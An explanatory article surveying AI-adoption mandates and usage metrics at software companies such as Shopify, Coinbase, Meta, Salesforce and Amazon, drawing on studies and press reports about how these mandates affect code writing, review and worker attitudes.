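# Corporate AI-Adoption Mandates and Usage Metrics in Software Companies

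## What an AI-adoption mandate is and where humans act in software work

An AI-adoption mandate is an order or stated expectation from a company's management that its staff use AI tools, whether or not it carries a penalty. Many software companies have issued them since 2025. Many also measure how much their employees use the tools, or set targets for how much code AI should write or how much work engineers should finish. Most of the tools run on large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write code from a description in ordinary English.

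*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told engineers to double their output. It deliberately defines "mandate" broadly, to cover everything from a stated expectation to enforced adoption. Its two examples fall near opposite ends of that range. The e-commerce company Shopify called effective AI use a fundamental expectation of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. A reader who knows only that a company has a mandate therefore knows little about what happens to an engineer who ignores it. The broad definition is still useful because an expectation can change people's behavior without any threat when it comes from whoever sets their pay.

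### Adoption by order and adoption by choice

Much AI use begins as voluntary adoption, in which workers try a tool without being ordered to and keep it only if it helps. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) describes a common starting point where developers take up Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude Code or Cursor on their own, while the company's procedures for quality checks, data privacy and software licences stay the same.

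The most detailed picture of how a tool spreads when a company makes it available comes from Microsoft. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), who work at Microsoft, followed tens of thousands of the company's engineers from January to late April 2026. They studied who took up Copilot CLI, an AI program that engineers operate by typing commands in a text window. Each week they checked which engineers opened it for the first time and how many of those engineers' colleagues had used it in the previous 14 days.

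Engineers were much more likely to try the tool when their colleagues had used it. If more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had used it, an engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher than if none had. For example, if an engineer with no such colleagues had a 2% chance of trying it in a given week, the other engineer's chance would be about 6%. When an engineer's direct manager used the tool, the odds were 82% higher.

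That last figure is hard to interpret because a manager who uses a tool in front of the team may be showing that it works or showing what he expects of them. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared engineers within the same broad division and the same week, which controls for some differences in how hard senior leaders pushed, but not for the influence of an individual manager. People who work together also tend to have similar problems, so the same tool may suit all of them. The pattern is consistent with voluntary spread but doesn't prove that it occurred.

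In the same data, engineers who had already used the older version of Copilot inside their code editor had up to 83% higher odds of trying the new one than engineers who had not. But their odds of staying with it, meaning they used it on at least 5 of the first 14 days, were 12 to 15% lower. A mandate can easily get engineers to try a tool once, since that takes a few minutes. Continued use is better evidence that the tool helps, at least where nobody is tracking usage.

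Some companies do more than offer AI tools but stop short of requiring their use. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a company under the name SoftHouse where adoption was "supported rather than prescribed". SoftHouse gave each project an "AI ambassador", a colleague whose job was to promote the tools and share know-how. But it also expected 50% of its software engineers to adopt AI, and it wanted its people to reach the upper levels of a five-level scale that ran from novice to advanced user of AI agents. The 50% target leaves any single engineer free to decline, but the goal of moving people up the scale leaves less room to do so and comes close to a mandate under the broad definition.

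### One code change from request to release

Following a single piece of work helps show what an order to use AI can and cannot change. Suppose a customer of an online invoicing service asks for a button that downloads a year's invoices as a spreadsheet. Someone writes down the request and an engineer takes it on. A few years ago, the engineer would have found the relevant files, typed the new code and tested it on her own machine.

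Now she may hand the request to a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps after one instruction. The agent searches the company's code for the part that handles invoices, edits some files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again. It stops when the tests pass or when it needs an answer from her. Simpler AI assistants only suggest the next few lines while she types, and she accepts or ignores each suggestion.

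All this consumes tokens, the units AI companies use to measure and bill use. A token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one. The files and error messages the agent reads count as well as the code it writes, so a long task can use far more tokens than the finished code contains. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a press report that put the lowest rate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at $5 per million tokens. At that rate, a task that uses three million tokens costs $15, even if the button doesn't work.

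Once the engineer is satisfied, she opens a pull request, a proposed code change that she submits for review before it joins the company's shared code. It shows, line by line, what the change would add and remove. A colleague then reads the proposal and asks questions, requests corrections or approves it. Some companies also run AI programs that review and comment on every pull request, so a record that a change "passed review" does not by itself mean that a second person read it.

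After approval, someone merges the pull request into the shared code. The company then builds a new version of the service and releases it to customers. In some companies a person decides when to release it. Others release every merged change automatically, so whoever decides to merge a change is also deciding to release it.

A person can therefore act at three points: writing the code, reviewing it, and deciding that it may ship. "Removing the human" can mean removing people from any one of these without the others. If an agent writes the invoice button and a colleague reads every line before approving it, AI has taken over only the writing, and even there the engineer chose what to ask for and judged the result. If she writes the code herself and only an AI program reviews and approves it, no human reviews it. If the company's systems merge and release anything that passes the tests and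 an AI review, a person once chose that rule, but nobody decides whether this particular change may ship.

An order to use AI tools directly concerns only the writing of code. An engineer can comply fully while her colleagues still read every change. The order affects review only if something else happens, such as agents producing more pull requests than reviewers have time to read, or managers separately deciding to let software approve changes, as the company that He and colleagues studied eventually did for some of its changes.

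Developers still use AI mostly well before release. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, runs a large yearly survey of programmers. According to its *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), people who develop with AI use it mainly to generate code in areas they know (67%) and to find and fix errors (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot the systems that customers depend on. In the full results (Stack Overflow, 2026), 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and about 7% said they trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions. These answers describe what individuals do and prefer, but a company can automate approval without consulting them.

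### How many developers use AI

Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) reports that 90% of software development professionals use AI at work, the figure usually cited for 2025. It comes from a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals worldwide by DORA, a Google research programme that studies how software teams perform. The figure covers product managers as well as developers, so it isn't limited to people who write code. The median respondent spent two hours a day working with AI.

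The best recent figure for daily AI use is 73%, from the Stack Overflow survey published in October 2026. This is a share of only those respondents who already use AI coding assistants or agents. He and colleagues cite the same survey when they say that over 70% of developers use AI daily, which a reader could easily take as a share of all developers.

The survey drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries, but its sample is not necessarily representative. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that respondents choose to take part and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the invitation. It is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the AI figures. The site's readers may be unusually keen on new tools, but the keenest AI users may have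 stopped visiting because they now ask an AI instead.

*AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a European survey from December 2026, in which the job board DevITJobs collected 15,729 responses from IT professionals. A still higher share, about 94%, said their workplace already uses AI tools, and 59% reported extensive use. The question about workplace use is looser because respondents can truthfully answer yes when only a few colleagues use AI, so the 94% does not measure individual adoption.

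The trend in these numbers matters more for understanding mandates than their current level. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts the share of developers using AI tools at 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The rise from 44% to 62% came before Shopify announced its expectation in April 2025 and before Coinbase's dismissals became news that August. These best-known mandates therefore cannot explain that rise, though some employers may have pressed their staff earlier and more quietly. The 2026 figures are harder to compare with earlier ones because, according to Our World in Data, the survey question changed from AI tools in the "development process" to AI tools or agents "in your role at work", and respondents were no longer asked whether they were developers by profession.

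### What an order adds

High use alone cannot show whether workers use AI by choice or to comply with a mandate. Two engineers who each use a coding agent on twenty days in a month count the same in every adoption figure above, even if one uses it because it saves her an hour a day and the other because his manager checks a usage dashboard.

Direct evidence suggests that some developers use AI to comply with management's expectations. Sugue (2026), in *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*, reports a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries by Adaptavist, a technology consultancy. Half said they use AI mainly to show management that they are adopting it, and 52% said they use it more often than necessary to meet their organisation's expectations. Of the Stack Overflow respondents, 62% had a favourable attitude to AI tools. The two surveys had different respondents and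 questions, but their results need not conflict, because a developer can like using AI for some tasks and use it for others only because her usage is being measured.

A test of a mandate should measure how much it raises AI use beyond the level engineers would have reached anyway because the tools are useful. Suppose 60% of a company's engineers use AI when the mandate arrives and 95% use it a year later. The mandate may not have caused the whole 35-point rise, because over the same year the models improved and engineers watched their colleagues work. If 85% would have been using AI by then without the mandate, it added 10 points, and some of that increase may come from people who open the tool only to be counted.

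A mandate can have the most effect on people who would not otherwise have tried the tools. Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, cites DORA's finding that about 30% of developers trust AI output "a little" or "not at all". Conaway accepts that counting use can get hesitant developers to experiment, and that a team cannot benefit from tools it never adopts, but adds that adoption does not guarantee any benefit. Developers also have some reason to use the tools without a mandate. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that Microsoft engineers who adopted the command-line agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, although merged pull requests are only a rough measure of useful work.

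The effect of a mandate is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same company in the same year without it, and the available comparisons are imperfect. Companies that issue mandates probably differ from those that don't, if only in their enthusiasm for AI. Early and late users within one company may also differ, since the early users may already have been unusually productive. Comparing a company before and after its mandate is difficult too. In the company that He and colleagues studied, some developers had adopted AI well before the announcement and most started afterwards, but the mandate reached everyone on the same date, so its direct effect could not be separated from other company-wide changes at that time. He and colleagues instead treat the mandate as a catalyst for adoption and measure the effect of adoption.

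The comparison also has to treat writing, review and the decision to ship separately. A mandate could greatly increase the amount of code that agents write and leave review as thorough as before. It could also increase that amount only a little, because engineers were turning to agents anyway, and still weaken review if managers demanded more output without giving reviewers more time.

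## What companies require and how they enforce it

Companies press their staff to use AI in at least six ways. The mildest is a stated expectation, where a chief executive tells everyone to use the tools and leaves managers to notice who doesn't. A tracked target adds a number for a whole group, such as the share of developers who use AI each week, and a dashboard that shows whether the group has reached it. A shortfall reflects more on the group's leader than on any one engineer. A question in the performance review is more personal, because a manager or colleague judges how an employee uses AI, and the answer can affect the employee's rating and bonus.

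A minimum quota sets how much each person must use AI. Software tracks this use, and someone who falls short may get a talk with a manager or a lower performance rating. Under a hiring condition, a team can't hire another engineer unless it first shows whoever controls the budget that AI can't do the work. In the strictest cases, a company dismisses people who don't comply.

This ranking is rough because an engineer may care less about an unenforced quota than about a review question that affects her bonus. Companies also combine these methods, as Shopify did in a single memo.

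### Shopify's memo

Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, sent the memo to staff in late March 2025 and then posted it on X, according to *Shopify CEO tells employees to prove AI can’t do jobs* (Nolan, 2025). He said he posted it because someone was already leaking it. Willison (2025), a programmer, quoted the memo on his blog on 7 April and called it "self-leaked".

In the Shopify memo, Lütke wrote that his earlier invitation for everyone to experiment with AI had been "too much of a suggestion". He replaced it with six requirements, and the broadest made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify". He wrote that staff were welcome to try opting out, but that he could not see that working. He did not define effective use, set a minimum amount or name a penalty, but he called stagnation "slow-motion failure", which an employee could reasonably read as a warning about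 their career.

His most specific instruction about daily work was that AI exploration should dominate the prototype phase of every project, when a team builds rough early versions to learn from. The instruction doesn't cover the finished code that customers use, so a team could follow it and still write that code by hand.

Lütke also added questions about AI use to self-reviews and peer reviews, so employees now have to assess how their coworkers use AI. He suspected that many people give up when their first prompt produces a poor result, and he thought peer feedback would help. The memo doesn't include the wording of the questions or how much they count toward a rating.

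Shopify also required employees to teach themselves to use AI and share what they learned, including their failures. It gave them Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and an internal chat tool to learn with. Lütke applied every rule to himself and the other executives.

The rule with the clearest consequence covers hiring. Before teams ask for more staff or other resources, they "must demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI". Lütke suggested they imagine what their area would look like if autonomous AI agents were already on the team. Nolan takes the rule to mean that Shopify will make no new hires unless staff can prove that AI can't do the job. The memo is a little less definite. Lütke did not say who judges the team's case, how much proof is enough, or whether the rule covers replacing someone who leaves.

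This is also the only part of the memo that could directly reduce the number of people working in software. The memo doesn't mention code review, but under its rule, a team that wanted to hire someone because its engineers couldn't keep up with reviewing pull requests would first have to explain why an AI reviewer wouldn't be good enough. The team might easily win that argument, but it wouldn't have to make it at a company where AI use is voluntary.

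Shopify has since begun tracking employees' token spend. In April 2026, *The Pulse*, Gergely's newsletter for software engineers, quoted Shopify's head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, as saying that the company shows this spend on each employee's internal profile and on a usage dashboard. Thawar talks to the heaviest users to find out what they are spending so much on.

### Targets for a whole group

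Amazon wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times. Early in 2026, the company began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards.

An individual developer can easily meet the weekly target, since asking one question on Monday counts the same as running agents all week. Amazon could also meet it with almost a fifth of its developers using no AI at all. The Decoder reports no penalty for a group that falls short, but if only six of a manager's ten developers use AI, the team lowers the company's figure, which gives the manager a reason to press the other four.

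Some executives have told employees to use AI as much as possible. Huxiu's *多少大厂牛马正在被强迫使用AI？* (2026), a Chinese article about forced AI use, repeats a magazine report on Yao Jinbo, chairman of the classified-advertising company 58.com. Yao reportedly told his team that the more tokens they used the better, whatever the cost. He asked when they would use up the company's AI chips so that it could buy the next batch, and lost his temper when he thought they were doing too little with AI. He set no numerical target and judged for himself whether employees were doing enough.

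*A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. He attached no penalty to using less. Nvidia sells the chips that process those tokens, so Huang has a commercial reason to want high use everywhere.

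A company can also set a target for output and let teams choose their tools. Salesforce challenged every engineering team to achieve "exponential productivity" within 90 days, a goal it deliberately set too high to reach by speeding up existing methods. Salesforce says it did not treat teams that missed the goal as failures, but used their results to find what was holding them back, including "approval chains", and made those obstacles the agenda for its next phase. Approval chains may include many kinds of sign-off besides code review, but the example shows how an output target can lead a company to reconsider its human checks, even if the target doesn't mention them.

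### AI in performance reviews

In mid-November 2025 Janelle Gale, Meta's head of people, told employees that "AI-driven impact" was now a "core expectation" and would count in their performance reviews from 2026. HR Grapevine's *‘Core priority’* (2025) quotes her memo, which describes an "AI-native future" and says "we want to recognize people who are helping us get there faster". The new criterion did not apply to 2025 reviews, but The Daily Star's *Meta to measure employee performance by 'AI impact'* (2025) reports that Meta was already encouraging staff to include their AI achievements in their self-assessments.

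Press accounts of the memo differ on what Meta would reward. HR Grapevine wrote that Meta would reward employees who score highly on AI usage, while The Daily Star described rewards for people who use AI to get exceptional results, alone or by helping their team. An engineer who spends few tokens on a small tool that fifty colleagues then use every day would have a larger impact but lower usage than one who leaves agents running all night on work that nobody needs. The phrase "AI-driven impact" fits the first engineer better, but a manager can look up usage much more quickly than assess impact.

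In January 2026, Meta introduced a review system called Checkpoint, which sorts employees into four categories and sets a bonus multiplier for each, according to Fortune (2026), which cites internal documents that Business Insider obtained. The best performers could receive a bonus of 200% or more, according to Munis. Neither report gives the share of a rating that depended on AI. That September, Meta removed "usage of AI" from its review guidance, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*.

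AI use also affects promotion at some employers. Huxiu cites a February 2026 Financial Times report that the consultancy Accenture had linked promotion to AI use.

In reviews at the end of 2026, managers at the cybersecurity company Mimecast consider AI when they grade their staff, but the company gives no credit for time saved. *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) quotes Tim Seamans, the executive in charge of speeding up AI adoption there: "We don't reward our people for how much they use it". Seamans said the company looks at the value people create and how they rethink their work. An employee who uses AI to finish a report three hours early therefore gets credit only for what she does with the time saved.

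Mimecast still expects employees to use AI. About half have set an "AI growth goal," such as earning a certificate or learning to build a team of agents. Bonuses depend partly on company-wide results that don't formally require AI, but Seamans called these results "almost unachievable" without it. He also said employees who don't adopt an "AI-native mindset" would tend to be rated as under-delivering. Outside the review, the company rewards higher certificates with larger token allowances, and it raffled off AirPods to encourage early sign-ups for training.

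Mimecast's AI agents also send managers regular reports on each employee's AI use and token efficiency. The company uses these to track adoption and to find "champions" whom managers can praise on team calls. The reports make its refusal to reward usage harder to apply, because a manager who has read for months that an engineer barely uses the tools must disregard that when judging the value of his work.

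As the 2026 performance reviews began in Singapore, managers struggled to tell whose thinking was behind an employee's work and how much of the work AI had done, according to AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026). A usage report doesn't solve this problem, because it can show that an employee used AI heavily in the week she wrote a design, but not which ideas in the design were hers.

### Minimum quotas

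Salesforce set a minimum amount for its engineers to spend on AI tools each month. According to an engineer there who spoke to Gergely, a small program on each engineer's Mac shows that person's spending, updated every 15 minutes. It also shows the expected minimum, which in spring 2026 was $100 a month for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. A separate web page lets anyone look up what any colleague has spent. Salesforce also had monthly limits of $250 and $170, but engineers could exceed them by pressing a button, and some departments had removed them.

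The $170 minimum is modest for anyone who works with coding agents, since twelve tasks a month like the earlier $15 example would reach it. The quota mostly affects engineers who use AI little or not at all. Gergely sums up the company's message as spend the minimum "or be flagged", but he doesn't report who does the flagging or what happens next. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026), a study of token spending at the software company JetBrains, also mentions the Salesforce minimum, but it cites Gergely and so isn't independent confirmation.

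Other companies count requests. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its internal AI assistant, or about ten each working day. Huxiu quotes Luo Fuli, who leads work on large language models at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, as saying publicly that members of her team who have fewer than 100 AI conversations a day can resign. In an eight-hour day, 100 conversations is about one every five minutes. Her remark covered one team that builds AI models. It caused an argument online, but Huxiu doesn't report that anyone lost a job over it.

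Huxiu reports that one department at an unnamed internet company in Shenzhen requires AI to generate more than 80% of each programmer's code. Programmers install a program that classifies their code when they upload it. The company checks the percentage every quarter, and a programmer who misses the target may get a worse rating for that quarter. A contractor laid off by the games company NetEase told Huxiu that managers there called in people with very low AI use to ask about it.

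An employer can also forbid staff to do certain tasks without AI. Chen Hang, the founder of the workplace app DingTalk, said in April 2026 that its staff may no longer write documents or take meeting notes themselves, because AI does both. If he sees a document written by a person, he criticises the author. This is stricter than a quota, because employees who have met a quota can do the rest of their work however they like.

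### The dismissals at Coinbase

Coinbase bought company-wide licences for two AI coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wanted engineers to start using them quickly. Colleagues told him that this might take several quarters. He "went rogue", as he put it, and posted a Slack message to every engineer. *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports Armstrong's account from an August 2025 podcast.

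The message gave engineers until the end of the week to set up the AI assistants. Armstrong told them they did not have to use the assistants every day yet, because training would come first. Anyone who missed the deadline had to meet him on Saturday and explain why. Some of those who came had a reason he accepted, such as having just returned from a trip. He said that those without a good reason were fired.

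The engineers Armstrong fired at Coinbase had ignored a direct order to set up the AI tools, which would have taken a few minutes, and had no excuse that satisfied him. He et al. describe them as engineers who did not adopt the tools, but Armstrong demanded much less than adoption that week. An engineer could have installed Cursor on Friday, never opened it again and kept her job, at least for the time being. The dismissals show how seriously Armstrong took the order, but they are little evidence of how Coinbase treats an engineer who sets up the tools and rarely uses them.

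Armstrong did not say how many people he had fired, and Coinbase did not immediately respond to Fortune's questions. The number may not have mattered much to the employees who stayed, since Armstrong had already fired people over AI when he made later requests about it, including his goal of having it write half of the company's code.

The table lists the main requirements. Where the date of an order is unclear, it gives the date of the report.

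| Company | Date | Requirement | Measure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify | March 2025 | Use AI effectively; show why AI can't do the work before asking for staff | Review questions; the team's own case | No stated penalty for individuals; a team may not get new staff |
| Coinbase | Reported August 2025 | Set up AI coding assistants within a week | Whether the engineer had done so | Saturday meeting; dismissal without a good reason |
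| Meta | November 2025, for 2026 | Show "AI-driven impact" | Manager's review | Rating and bonus |
| Salesforce | Reported April 2026 | Spend at least $170 a month on two AI tools | Dollars spent | A flag, with unknown results |
| Amazon | Reported May 2026 | More than 80% of developers use AI weekly | Share of developers | None reported |
| 58.com | Reported June 2026 | Use as many tokens as possible | Tokens; the chairman's questions | A scolding |
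| Xiaomi (one team) | Reported June 2026 | At least 100 AI conversations a day | Number of conversations | An invitation to resign |
| Mimecast | Reported December 2026 | Use AI to create value | Manager's review; reports on AI use | Rating; larger token allowances for certificates |

None of these requirements tells anyone to stop reviewing code.

### What employees believe managers watch

Employees may care less about a company's written policy than about what they think their managers look at. Amazon told its staff that token counts would not affect performance reviews. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that several of them told the Financial Times they worried managers watched the counts anyway. One employee, whom The Decoder also quotes, said, "Managers are looking at it."

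Amazon may be keeping token counts out of performance reviews, and its employees may still be right to worry about them. A manager can leave the counts out of a written review and still think less of an engineer whose name is always near the bottom of a leaderboard. The engineer can't see everything that went into her rating, so she can't check whether the company kept its word, and a few extra prompts take little effort. The accounts of anonymous employees who spoke to reporters don't show how common this worry is at Amazon, but the Adaptavist survey suggests that it exists at other companies too. In October 2026 Amazon went further and told engineers to be more selective about when they use AI, according to a CNBC report that Agarwal and colleagues cite.

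Worried employees can treat a usage dashboard as a quota. An engineer at Microsoft told Gergely that the company has internal dashboards for AI use, token use and the percentage of code that AI writes. The engineer, who was fairly new and worried about job security, deliberately used extra tokens to avoid looking like someone who uses too little AI. Gergely reports no minimum at Microsoft, so the engineer had to guess how much use was safe.

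Meta and some of its employees disagree about what its policy was. When Meta changed its review guidance in September 2026, a spokesman told Wired that the company had always judged people by their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in performance reviews. Some employees saw it differently, according to *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026). They had some grounds for doing so. *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定* (龙) reports that earlier in the year Meta had put token use and AI-assisted coding among the hundreds of measures that its performance-management system tracks. Tracking a measure doesn't prove that it changed anyone's rating, but an employee who knows that her token count is stored in the same system as her performance record will probably assume that it matters.

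In May 2026, Meta said it would lay off 8,000 people, about 10% of its workforce. In July, 26 of them sued. According to *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026), their complaint alleges that Meta used token-usage dashboards, records of keystrokes and other activity, and performance rankings partly produced by algorithms to help choose whom to lay off. All 26 had taken legally protected leave, about half of them for pregnancy or to care for family.

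Meta replied that the claims "lack merit and are not based on facts", and that people, not AI, made its decisions about staff. Those people could still have looked at token counts. If they did, the counts would have been misleading in these cases, because an engineer on parental leave uses no tokens and so looks the same on a dashboard as a colleague who refuses to use AI.

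## Why managers require AI use and why some workers object

Defenders of mandates usually argue that workers will otherwise adopt even a useful tool too slowly, or drop it too soon. In their study of the medical-device company, Gong and colleagues list three reasons this might happen. Workers may prefer their routines, may not want to spend time learning, and may fear that showing what AI can do will put their jobs at risk.

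### The argument from slow adoption

Learning a tool takes time before it saves any. Suppose an engineer needs 20 hours to get good at a coding agent, which then saves her two hours a week. She breaks even after ten weeks. But if she has a release due in three weeks, learning the agent now will make her late, and after that release there will be another. She may also gain less from learning it than her employer does, because her manager may fill the two hours she saves each week with extra work.

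To support this step, an employer would have to follow the same people for months and see whether a slow start turns into a lasting gain. Murphy-Hill and colleagues' estimate of a gain at Microsoft offers some support, but that gain comes from engineers who chose to adopt the tools. Engineers who didn't adopt them may have had good reason to expect less benefit.

Some people give up after a poor first result, as Lütke suspected many Shopify employees did. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (Miller, Choudhuri et al., 2025) describes a developer who had an AI agent make similar changes to 15 files, got errors when compiling the code, and went back to doing the work by hand. A teammate with similar difficulties at first typed only a few words, as if into a search engine, but gradually learned to explain the goal, what had been tried and how it had failed.

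Giving up early isn't always a mistake, though. An engineer who works on unusual code may find out in an hour that the tool doesn't help with it. A better test is whether people keep using a tool after their company stops pushing them to. Researchers saw this happen at a large online education company in China, where an algorithm helped sales staff choose teachers for prospective students' trial classes. According to Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, staff had underused the algorithm. The researchers made it compulsory for a time only so that they could test its performance fairly, and were surprised when staff kept using it afterwards, one of them told CUHK Business School in Hong Kong. This is good evidence that compulsion can overcome distrust. It is weaker evidence about coding agents, because accepting a suggested teacher takes far less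 skill than directing an agent and checking its code.

Fear of job loss is the third reason, and the evidence on it is mixed. Miller and colleagues found that developers who rarely used AI often worried that it would make some jobs obsolete. Frequent users saw the same threat, but many responded by learning the tools to keep up with other developers. An employer who cites this fear as a reason for a mandate would need to show that the fear lowers use overall.

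The employer concludes from these steps that voluntary use will stay below the level that benefits the company. The medical-device company seems to fit this argument, since its assistant could help a salesperson prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes of searching by hand, yet only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month. First-time use jumped after the company issued its quota on 31 March 2025. But the company had opened the assistant to staff on 1 March, so voluntary use had only a month to spread from one colleague to another, the way it seems to have spread at Microsoft.

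Armstrong gave engineers at Coinbase one week to set up Cursor because he didn't want to wait for them to adopt AI on their own, as his colleagues evidently expected them to do eventually. He has since said that AI lets engineers ship in days what used to take a team weeks. If so, Coinbase would have lost a lot of output by waiting. But the models also improved a great deal over the same period, so he would need to show that the deadline brought those gains forward. A deadline for setting up a tool may do little to make engineers learn to use it well any sooner.

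### When demands for output leave no time to learn

Even if workers do learn too slowly, an order to use AI tools doesn't give them time to learn. Miller and colleagues came across this problem while studying why some developers use AI much more than others on the same team at a large multinational software company that heavily promotes AI. They don't name the company. Five of the nine authors, including Murphy-Hill and Butler, work at Microsoft.

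The researchers counted the days on which each developer used GitHub Copilot in April and May 2025. They looked for pairs who had the same manager, job title, seniority, country and main programming language but very different usage. Of the 670 developers they invited, 315 agreed to take part, and the final sample was 27 pairs. Frequent users had used Copilot on a median of 33 days, and infrequent users on a median of 5.5. Miller interviewed the infrequent user in each pair first, then asked the frequent user about the obstacles their teammate had described, without telling either that the other was in the study.

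Frequent users tended to treat Copilot as a colleague they could work through problems with. They used it for many kinds of tasks, and when it failed, they tried again with smaller steps. Infrequent users more often saw it as another software feature. They tended to limit it to a few safe uses and give up on it sooner when the results were disappointing.

But developers in both groups said their managers expected more from them because they had AI, which often meant tighter deadlines. With less time to experiment, they went back to methods they knew would work, so they never got good enough with AI for it to save them time. Miller and colleagues call this the "productivity pressure paradox". One developer described it as a "chicken or egg problem", because developers needed better prompts to get more done with AI but got less done while learning to write them.

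Pressure to use AI and pressure to produce more can therefore conflict. Some developers welcomed the pressure to use AI. One who had given up on Copilot planned to try again because management had been sending more messages about it. Another said the team had done little with the tool because its leaders hadn't pushed. This supports the employer's view that people sometimes need prompting. Many developers lacked time and examples from their own code. Some had three to five days a semester set aside for learning. One was so overwhelmed by invitations to AI training, more than ten in some weeks, that they were tempted to skip them all.

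The paired design is good at showing how two people in nearly the same job come to use AI differently, but it is weaker evidence for the paradox. Both members of a pair had the same manager, so pressure from above can't by itself explain why one used Copilot much more than the other. It may explain why both learned less than they could have, but to find out, a company would have to relax deadlines for some teams and compare them with the rest. Miller and colleagues say that their interviews can't establish cause and effect. They also counted only Copilot use, so someone who worked all day in another AI tool could be counted as an infrequent user. AI tools have also changed so much since the spring of 2025 that the time needed to learn them may have changed.

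The researchers deliberately don't report how many developers described each problem, since 54 volunteers can't show how common it is. Surveys can do that better, and the Adaptavist survey suggests that pressure from management to use AI is widespread. But surveys, like interviews, depend on people telling the truth about themselves, and people may be less truthful with their bosses. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees lie about how much AI has helped them. A manager who asks the team whether the tools are worth it may therefore get an overly positive answer and take it as a reason for a stricter mandate.

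### What employees get out of it

Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a November 2026 Washington Post report on why AI mandates at work can backfire. Some employers in the report require workers to use a set number of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms. Arvind Karunakaran, a management scholar at Stanford University, told the Post that mandates may raise productivity in the short term, but that over time employees tend to feel devalued, start to ask what they themselves gain from using AI, and look for ways to do only enough to comply. The Post also cites a survey by Gallup and the nonprofit Jobs for the Future in which more than half of employees said they have less say than they want over new technology at work.

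Karunakaran was drawing on research that Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* describes in more detail. He and two colleagues interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services firm. People who had to use AI said it had stripped their work of meaning, and they became less keen to learn. One was reluctant to pick up new skills because they might be out of date within a month.

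The researchers also watched two divisions of the law firm for nearly two years. The divisions were almost identical in size, practice area and pay, and had the same AI tool for drafting contracts. In one, the manager told paralegals that the tool would help them produce documents faster. They used it for their existing tasks and felt like "just another cog in the machine". In the other, the manager asked paralegals which tasks bored them and what they had always wanted to do but never had time for. These paralegals began using the tool for legal research and asked to join strategy meetings with the attorneys. They used it 58% more than the first group and experimented with it 70% more.

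The second group also had formal training, weekly lunches to share what they had learned, and protected time each week to explore, so the manager's pitch can't account for all of their heavier use. The developers in Miller and colleagues' study lacked protected time, and here the group that had it used the tool more. However, the comparison is between two ways of introducing a tool, and doesn't show what would have happened if one division had faced a quota. The evidence that mandates themselves put people off comes from the interviews. Heavier use also doesn't prove that the second group did better legal work.

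### The letter from Amazon employees

Amazon employees have made the most public objection to compulsory AI use. In late November 2025, more than 1,000 of them signed the *AI Open Letter* from Amazon Employees for Climate Justice (AECJ) to the chief executive, Andy Jassy, and his leadership team. The signatories say that Amazon is forcing them to use AI "while investing in a future where it's easier to discard us". They say they are expected to produce more in less time and are told to build AI tools for wasteful purposes, while Amazon invests little in their careers.

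On AI at work, they demand working groups of non-managers with real power over whether and how their part of the company uses AI, and over how it carries out any AI-related layoffs or hiring freezes. They don't ask Amazon to stop using AI. With these groups, an engineer who thinks a tool is wasting her time could tell someone other than the manager who tracks her usage.

The copy of the letter with 1,039 employee signatures lists job titles but no names, and AECJ says it verifies signatories before adding them. Many are software engineers, but others include warehouse workers, delivery drivers and a therapist. Paoli (2025), in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*, compares the number with a workforce of about 1.53 million, so roughly one employee in 1,500 signed. The letter also covers Amazon's carbon emissions and its work for the military and immigration authorities, so some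 signatories may not object to the AI tools. Other employees who do object may have been afraid to sign. The letter is therefore very poor evidence of how many employees object, though it is good evidence of what some of them object to.

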